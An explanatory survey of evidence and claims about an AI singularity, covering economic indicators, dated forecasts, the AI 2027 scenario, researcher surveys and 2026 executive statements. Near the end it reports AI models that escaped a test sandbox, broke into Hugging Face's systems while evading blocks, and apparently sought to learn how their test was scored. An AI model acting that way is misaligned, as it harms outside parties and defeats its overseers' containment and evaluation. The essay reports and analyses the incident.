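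Even the two strong results, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in the capital stock, don't show that AI has changed anything. Both indicators have continued upward trends that began long before modern AI. The method compares recent values with the level of the trend in 2010, so an indicator can score highly just by continuing to rise as it did before. The researchers chose this comparison deliberately, because a persistent trend could be part of a slow transformation.

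None of Nordhaus's verdicts has clearly reversed. His positive results for capital's share and information capital still hold, though computers and similar equipment have only returned to the share of business equipment they had in the early 2000s. His negative verdict on productivity is less secure because productivity growth has picked up, but that growth remains within its normal range and far below 20 percent a year. The Stanford group does not track the other three tests because it considers the direction of the capital-output test ambiguous and lacks regular data for the other two.

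### Why national accounts could miss an explosion

An intelligence explosion would begin inside AI research, which is a very small part of the economy. National accounts also value a company's in-house research at its cost, because nobody buys the result. If a company spent $20 billion on research and AI made that research ten times as productive, statisticians would still record $20 billion. The extra progress would become visible only when customers used the resulting products. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled is therefore compatible with ordinary productivity figures.

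Other businesses then need time to adopt better AI, since they have to reorganise work, retrain staff and sometimes wait for regulators. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to change their layouts. Brynjolfsson calls this pattern a productivity J-curve. Companies initially spend money and working hours on changes that don't appear in output, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.

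The effect on total output also depends on how much of the economy's work AI can do. If AI did for free all the work that now accounts for 5 percent of costs, and nothing else changed, the economy could produce only about 5 percent more. A large advance in software might therefore have a modest effect until AI could also do physical work or speed up other sciences.

The delay matters more if growth is fast. In some models of a software explosion, most of the growth happens within months. National accounts appear quarterly, and statisticians revise them afterwards. The estimate of US productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026, for example, rose from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. An explosion could start and finish inside a company before there were enough economic data to distinguish it from a good year.

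Ordinary growth figures are only weak evidence against an explosion that is about to start, because they would look much the same whether or not one was coming. They are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. They would also become more informative over time. If AI research kept accelerating for ten years while productivity growth stayed near 2 percent, the likely explanation would be bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

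Interest rates might give an earlier signal, because they depend partly on what people expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect high returns want to borrow more, both of which push rates up. In an earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracker, US real interest rates were neutral, but by July 2026 they counted as mild evidence. Government borrowing can also raise rates, and rates can't provide early evidence of an explosion that investors don't expect.

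## Dated predictions, scenarios and expert surveys

Interest rates are only indirect evidence of what people expect. Many writers have explicitly predicted a year for human-level or superhuman AI, and some of those years have passed.

### The best-known dates

| Forecaster | Prediction | What would count as success | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | A machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity | Missed |
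| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the processing power of a brain by 2010 | Ten trillion operations a second, on his estimate | Achieved early, but without human-level AI |
| Moravec, 1999 | Human-level machines by about 2040 | Robots that reason as well as people | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | A superhuman mind, made by any route | Open, four years left |
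| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Open, three years left |
| Kurzweil | The singularity by 2045 | Differs between his books | Open |

Moravec's predictions show the danger of predicting machine intelligence from hardware. By 2010, the fastest supercomputers were more than a hundred times as powerful as he had thought necessary, yet none came close to human intelligence, because nobody knew how to write the software. By then he had raised his estimate of the brain's processing power and moved his date for human-level machines to 2040.

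Kurzweil's 2029 prediction is much easier to check than his 2045 one. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges hold typed conversations with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The bet's rules require each judge to talk to each candidate for two hours. Language models have already fooled judges in five-minute conversations, which is a much easier test. Even if Kurzweil wins, that would not show that a machine could do everything people can, and it would be even weaker evidence for a singularity.

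Technology executives now give much earlier dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in early 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction still has another year to come true. Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. That date has passed, but people can still argue about whether he was right because there is no agreed test.

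### A database of predictions

A few famous forecasts may not be typical. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common.

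About a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too distant for anyone to disprove the prediction during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

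Someone who always predicts that something will happen "in twenty years" will be wrong in most decades and right in one, without being any more skilled in that one. One correct date is therefore weak evidence of insight. The failure of earlier dates is also weak evidence that the next one will fail.

The paper's most striking finding, that experts' predictions look like other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, for example, a model, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

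| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse and don't show which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led them to become experts rather than resulted from their expertise.

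Armstrong and Sotala's main reason for distrusting these dates does not depend on the faulty comparison. Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right and can break a problem into parts. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone predicting human-level AI may wait decades. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that people predict how long hard work will take much better than when someone will have a new idea. Forecasts such as Moravec's treat AI as a matter of more computing power, which is reasonable only if no new ideas are needed.

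### AI 2027

Forecasters can get feedback sooner by predicting intermediate steps. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, does this for a fictional company called OpenBrain. It expresses AI's effect on research as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

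| Date in the scenario | Stage | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI assistants help with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | AI does all coding better than people | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI does all AI research better than people | 25 |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies work at 50 times human speed | 50 |

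In the story, AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task by December 2027. The story then has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down long enough to make its AI safe.

The multiplier covers only algorithms, which the scenario treats as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast. In the scenario's March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but research goes only four times as fast because experiments still need chips.

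The scenario divides the claim of runaway progress into parts that can turn out wrong independently. If AI took over coding at a real company on schedule but research went only twice as fast, the scenario would be right about coding and wrong about bottlenecks. The mechanism would still look sound if AI took over coding two years late and research then went four times as fast, although the date would be wrong.

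The later steps are less precise than they appear. The AI Futures Project thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

### How the scenario is doing

Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, graded it in February 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that pace, the progress that the scenario expects in 12 months would take about 18 months.

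Some of the scenario's predictions were too high and others too low. It predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the actual figure reached about $20 billion.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging them individually gives 75 percent, but nearly half concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 104 percent of the pace in a typical run of their forecasting model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error. The 66 percent figure is the fairer grade for what they told readers, although 104 percent is a better test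 of the model.

In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the increase may come from the method, because this grading dropped some old predictions, including the coding scores that the scenario had missed in mid-2025. The prediction that China would merge its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026 appears to have failed. Leading American companies also had weaker security than OpenBrain had in the scenario.

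A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the February average hid the most important failure. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, the scenario's central quantity, was growing at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In their view, the speed-up had grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. That is a fair defence of the predicted trend, but the starting point also matters, because in a feedback loop a smaller speed-up now slows progress towards the next one.

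METR's later assessment of Anthropic fits the scenario better. Its central figures put AI's own effect at a multiplier of about 1.8, close to the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026. However, METR's figures cover all progress in the models' abilities, not only progress in algorithms.

None of these grades tests the predicted intelligence explosion. A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterwards. The AI Futures Project likewise says that its forecasts up to 2026 mostly extend existing trends and that the later ones are much less certain. The explosion predicted in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is also untested. The essay expects it between 2027 and 2029, and in mid-2026 *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marked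 that prediction as "pending".

Outsiders can also follow the scenario through the *AI 2027 Tracker*, which lists the evidence for and against each prediction and what would change its status. The tracker is run independently of the AI Futures Project but uses the project's own grading as one of its reference points, so its assessments are not completely independent.

### Why detail misleads

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable but often more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, even though relations break off in every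 case where both events happen.

*AI 2027* contains dozens of such details. If ten developments each had an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11 percent. In an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to disagree with. For example, the story gives its AI particular goals, and he recalled giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

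Lifland also explained why a scenario should not simply describe the most likely event at each point. If each month has a 3 percent chance of an extraordinary event, most likely none will happen in any given month, but there is a 52 percent chance of at least one over two years. A scenario made up only of the most likely months would therefore have too few extraordinary events. He thought *AI 2027* probably had too few such events.

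The title *AI 2027* caused confusion. Most of the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to take off, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50 percent chance, were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* reports that when Kokotajlo later said the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 even at publication, an OpenAI employee replied "bro what".

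The AI critic Gary Marcus took the longer timelines as a retreat, writing in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now doubted that AGI would arrive this decade. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder has arrived when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

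In the August update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at leading companies code twice as fast as they would without it, a gain of 100 percent. He expected this gain to double every five months, which would make them 3 times as fast after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty. He set the threshold for the automated coder at 20 times, which this trend would reach in May 2028.

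If engineers were 1.5 times as fast in August, the date would be five months later, because the gain would have to double once more. If they were 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date would move to spring 2030. Forecasts based on company revenue and on the length of coding tasks gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose many inputs by judgement and admit they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance that it would arrive by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible.

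### What AI researchers think

Surveys can reach people who have no scenario of their own to defend. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent, and released the results in 2017. They asked whether a version of the intelligence explosion argument was "broadly correct". It held that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of those who answered, 29 percent said the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 50 percent said this was unlikely or quite unlikely, and the rest gave it about an even chance.

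Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. According to AI Impacts, the research group that ran the 2023 round, 9 percent of respondents chose "quite likely" and 20 percent chose "likely", again a total of 29 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median answer of 41 to 60 percent in all three rounds. The researchers also asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions within 2 or 30 years of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

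| Round | Response rate | Answers on the explosion argument | Vastly better within 2 years (median) | Vastly better within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 232 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 17% | 386 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 15% | 299 | 10% | 60% |

The answers barely changed across survey rounds, although AI changed enormously. Researchers may have had settled views, or they may have given the question little thought and guessed the same way each time. The last round also took place before reasoning models existed and before anyone had measured the acceleration of 2026.

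The wording limits what the answers can show. Respondents could accept the argument and still reject the singularity, because a tenfold speed-up might level off. Small changes in wording can also shift forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of machines being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. The two milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap comes more from how the questions were worded than from what respondents expect of AI.

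Interviews can show the reasons behind such answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviewees included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

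Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The most commonly mentioned constraint was computing power, which came up in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

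Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. One interviewee with experience at an AI company said colleagues there had watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

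Company researchers see unreleased models, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics have less to gain from hype, but some admitted that they had hardly considered the question. The disagreement between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of which is right. The sample also can't show how common each view is, because ten of the 25 participants came through personal recommendations or contacts from an AI safety training programme.

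The answers about what would change people's minds may be the most useful. Several interviewees pointed to the length of tasks that AI can do alone, which was then one or two hours, and one suggested 40 hours as a milestone. By spring 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours.

### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels repeatedly ask the same people for probabilities and score their forecasts when the answers are known. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) predicted how far AI research would accelerate and how society would change under several hypothetical test results. This design can show whether two people disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what would follow from it. The study was a pilot with only 18 participants, so it could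 not establish what experts in general believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The average expert on the panel gives a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of "slow" progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. That leaves about 49 percent for "moderate" progress.

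*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that these percentages come from asking panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 25 percent for an outcome they considered impossible. The critic also objected that the institute had reported the figures as the chance of each scenario, when panellists were only choosing the closest match, and the institute agreed to correct this. The 23 percent is therefore a rough sign of how experts lean. Even if progress were rapid, that would fall well short of proving a singularity.

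Forecasters have a clearer record on narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey from the start of 2025. Participants expected AI to score 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Looking at only one of these measures would therefore give a misleading impression of whether forecasters were too optimistic about AI.

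Combining many forecasts helps most when people make different mistakes. If a hundred forecasters each miss a date by about ten years in unrelated directions, their average will typically be off by about one year. But averaging doesn't remove an error they all share, such as a habit of placing AI twenty years away. This is a serious problem for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because nobody has seen one and everyone is reading the same few arguments and measurements. Panels can still show how beliefs change as evidence arrives, if the wording of the questions stays the same. A panel that accurately predicted when AI would take over coding, and how much research would speed up as a result, would deserve more trust in its forecast of the next step.

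## Statements that the singularity has begun

In 2025 and 2026, several technology executives, including founders and heads of leading AI companies, said that the singularity had already begun, while forecasters were still debating when it would happen. Such announcements were not new. Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (2023) said the debate "comes in waves".

### A gentle singularity

In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the singularity was near but that it was unclear which side of it he was on. In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

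Altman uses the language of Vinge's school when he writes of an "event horizon", but he does not treat the future as unknowable. He predicts AI systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027, and he expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

He argues mainly from accelerating change. In his account, the singularity happens "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve" of exponential progress, which always looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. But an exponential curve has no natural "elbow", so no point on it marks the start of a takeoff.

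The feedback loop is a better candidate for a starting point. Altman reports that scientists already say AI makes them two or three times as productive, and he argues that progress would change greatly if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguishes from an AI system rewriting its own code autonomously. Fortune (2025) took him to mean that researchers were using AI to develop better AI. Altman also describes two slower loops. In one, AI's earnings pay for more data centres, and in the other, robots eventually build other robots.

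The comparison to a larva implies that this loop will mature, but people disagree about whether it will. The scientists' estimates show at most that AI helps with research, and METR's surveys suggest that people overestimate how much it helps.

Altman's prediction for 2026 could have failed, but it came true when AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. A failure would not have refuted his claim about the event horizon, however, so the success does little to support it. He also explains in advance why people may notice nothing, writing that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". The singularity would then be confirmed whether life became strange or stayed ordinary, because ordinary life would count as evidence that the singularity was gentle. Popper objected to Adler's psychology for the same reason, that any outcome could be counted as confirmation.

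### From the foothills to "in the singularity"

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, made a more modest claim on 20 May 2026, saying that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, Hassabis described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for it. The foothills image suggests that faster progress lies ahead, which fits either accelerating change or an intelligence explosion. The claim would be wrong if progress levelled off, but it includes no date, so Hassabis could repeat it for decades.

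Elon Musk has made several such statements. On 23 February 2025 he wrote that people were "on the event horizon of the singularity", as Klainerman recalls. In January 2026, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, he posted that they had entered it. On 22 July he wrote, "We are in the Singularity," in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he cited AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. These July events cannot have been his original reason, because he had said the same thing six months earlier.

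About a week later, Musk added that AI was "already superhuman at many things", quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This is closest to Vinge's meaning, which requires superhuman minds, but the standard is too low. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997, and pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic long before that. Unless Musk specifies how many things, or which ones, no test could show he is wrong.

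Altman made his best-known remark in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July: "We are now, like, in the singularity." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he added that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way". He described the change as part of one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, so he still seems to mean accelerating change. In the passages the news reports quote, he offers no definition or evidence.

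Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own statement. Russell pointed out that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This is a good objection if the singularity is an intelligence explosion, which requires AI to do much of the research. It is a weaker objection to the claim that technology is changing unusually fast.

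### Stripe's choice of date

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, told investors in a letter on 19 August 2026 that they had "decided" the singularity began on 1 January that year. They had already used this date in the spring. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded that season, Patrick Collison said they had opened their event the day before by proclaiming "day 119 of the singularity", which is 29 April counting from 1 January.

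*The silicon god delusion*, a critical commentary, quotes their reasoning at length. They call the term "fuzzy" and distance themselves from predictions of a new age. They say they saw "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate of people starting companies, and decided to take it seriously. Their claim is about accelerating change and does not mention superhuman minds. TechSpot, which defined the singularity as AI becoming smarter than people, remarked that Stripe was presumably using another definition.

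An inflection is a change in the direction of a trend, so the Collisons disagree with Altman, who describes progress as a smooth curve. Their version is easier to check, because their main example would fail if the rate at which people start companies had not risen, or fell back to its old trend. According to Gizmodo, that example was the only meaningful evidence they offered. It is weak evidence of a singularity in any stronger sense, because AI could lead people to start many more companies simply by making software cheaper to write. The choice of 1 January is a bookkeeping convention, and a decision to operate on some basis is not a claim that could be false, though it may be unwise.

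### Jack Clark's lecture

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case that the singularity has begun on 17 October 2026, to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up science and technology, so that people struggle to keep up. Clark says 2026 has brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

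Clark's argument starts from economists' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. He thinks AI can reverse this trend by adding to the supply of researchers. AI has already had a similar effect in software, where Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

He then argues that the same thing is starting to happen in science:

- In mathematics, AI systems have tackled long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and often supplied the central insight.
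- In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find new drug candidates, and drugs that AI largely designed are in trials.
- In robotics, AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves.

Clark considers it especially important that one general technology, and often a single model, lies behind most of these results.

The full lecture, which Clark reprints in *Huawei kernel benchmarks; airborne drone detection*, adds test results. On FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of difficult mathematical problems, the best score rose from 2 percent in November 2024 to 94 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems written by physicists. Its score rose to 98 percent after the physicists checked its apparent mistakes and found that several were errors in their own answers.

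Clark's next and most important argument is that research at the frontier requires creativity, so AI that succeeds at it should also succeed in many other fields, including AI research, with a possibly "explosive effect on innovation". The world has about ten million scientists, and he asks what would happen if they directed a billion virtual ones. He concludes that governments should build laboratories and robots to make use of so many discoveries, and should exercise restraint in developing AI.

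#### Has science become faster?

Clark defines the singularity by the pace of progress, but most of his evidence is about what AI can do. The two are closely linked in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build anything. They are less closely linked in biology. If a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test, instant design by AI would cut the total from ten years to eight, making the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

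Clark recognises this problem. He warns that a large number of proposed drugs would be of little use if laboratories could test only a handful, and he says there are already too few laboratories. He also expects the general speed-up "in the coming years". His evidence supports the claim that AI has begun to speed up mathematics and software, and it makes a wider acceleration more likely, but it does not show that science as a whole is already moving faster.

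His economic forecast is also conditional. If AI could do a broad range of tasks alone and businesses adopted it quickly, US output would reach $44 trillion by 2030 in Anthropic's model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* gives current output as $30.77 trillion, so the economy would have to grow by about 9 percent a year for four years. That rate would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is less than half the 20 percent a year that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity.

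Clark did not say what would prove him wrong, but his definition suggests a test. If drug development, materials science and energy research were advancing no faster in 2030 than in 2025, science as a whole would not have entered the period he describes, however well AI performed on exams.

#### Can AI now improve itself unaided?

The lecture offers less support for self-sustaining improvement. Klainerman argues that AI systems succeed by getting better at objectives people give them, whereas the great changes in science replaced the framework in which people stated their objectives. He asks, "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?", meaning that no series of small improvements to the old theory leads to the new one.

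He also compares self-improving AI with attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell, but not a set of them that sustains itself and reproduces. AI that improves one part of its own training under human direction may be just as far from a process that runs without people.

The comparison shows that having the parts is not enough, but not how hard it would be to combine them in AI. AI research may also need fewer revolutions than physics. AI companies have made much of their progress through small improvements, which AI is already good at finding.

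Clark's newsletter describes evidence that is more directly relevant to the question than anything in the lecture. TasteVal, a test from P-Zero Research, gives AI systems eight research problems in AI development and measures how well they design experiments and interpret the results. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did significantly better than a comparison group of 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The measured ability had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But people chose the problems, so the test doesn't measure how well AI systems can choose them, which is an important part of research. In FrontierML, another test that Clark describes, models received up to $200 per task to spend on training AI. A human researcher raised the average score by 66.1 points with that budget, and Opus 5.5 raised it by 58.8.

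Clark puts full self-improvement in the future. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May, Clark (2026) gave at least a 60 percent chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. In the last issue of his newsletter before the lecture, he wrote that 2027 now seemed more likely than 2028. In a June article about this kind of self-improvement, his company, Anthropic, wrote, "We are not there yet," and added that it is not inevitable.

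These forecasts are consistent with "the singularity is here" only if the singularity can begin before an intelligence explosion does. Clark quotes Vinge on superhuman intelligence and titles the lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, but he argues that change is accelerating. He describes each human scientist supervising hundreds or thousands of artificial ones, whereas in Good's intelligence explosion people have no more inventing to do.

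### Objections from researchers

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark in July, and Shivam reports their answers. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He is right if "singularity" means Good's intelligence explosion or Vinge's superhuman minds. By Kurzweil's 2005 definition, though, sufficiently rapid and far-reaching change is the singularity.

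Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from the people who set their objectives. This does not count against an intelligence explosion, because a company could instruct an AI system to build a better one and give its successor the same instruction. The process would continue whether or not the systems wanted anything. Agrawal's objection matters more to people who think the singularity requires machines with their own aims.

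Gary Marcus gave the most detailed reply, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the executives had defined the term, and then tries several definitions. Kurzweil's later definition requires people to merge with AI through brain implants, which has not happened. Marcus also thinks people can still see some way into the future, and he considers AI far from Good's ultraintelligent machine. By his count, AI could do at most two of ten difficult tasks he had listed for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He adds that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again.

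Marcus's complaint about definitions is justified, and Hassabis's "foothills" is the only executive's phrase he calls "safer". But his argument is weakest on the meaning that Altman, Stripe and Clark mostly rely on. Against the definition that technological growth "accelerates beyond human control", he argues that people could still shut AI down, which addresses control but not acceleration. The return of some office jobs shows that AI cannot yet replace those workers, but it is little evidence of how fast AI research is moving. His count of two tasks also dates from July, before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

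Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He gave little argument for rejecting the whole idea. In March, he had said that AGI had effectively arrived. The two statements are compatible, because AGI need not lead to a singularity. But Shivam lists Huang's March remark as one of four "declarations", alongside those of Hassabis, Altman and Musk, an example of how easily people conflate the two terms.

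James Barrat, who has written books about the dangers of AI, was the only person Shivam mentions who agreed with Altman. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

### The break-in and the news reports

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, the day before Musk's post and four days before Altman's podcast came out. The company had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. The models escaped from the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over several days, during which the models changed tactics whenever a route was blocked.

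The attack shows that AI systems can be persistent, skilful and hard to contain, but it is not good evidence of a singularity. On the security analyst's question of whether the models adopted aims of their own, Brian Jackson, research director at Info-Tech Research Group, thought they had not. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Jackson's view that a singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. METR's investigation in August concluded that the models were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Even if they had chosen their own goals, that would not have shown that AI was improving itself at a rising pace.

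News reports nevertheless linked the two stories. In its report on Altman, ABC News noted that he spoke days after his company's technology had hacked another company "on its own". Hoque opened his Fast Company column, *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, with the break-in before turning to what the singularity is. In a passage quoted by The Week, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argued that people see a mind at work in systems that talk like people, which makes a security failure "sound like an awakening".

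Several outlets made the link easier to draw by including a loss of human control in their definitions of the singularity, which is not part of the core claim of accelerating change, the event horizon or the intelligence explosion. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), based on a Reuters story, attributed such a definition to Clark, although he had spoken of the pace of science and urged his audience to control how AI develops.

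| Outlet | Definition of the singularity | Closest meaning | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Machines begin to accelerate their own evolution | Intelligence explosion | Arguably, but only with people's help |
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, and the rapid progress may be hard to control | Intelligence explosion, plus control | Partly, for the same reason |
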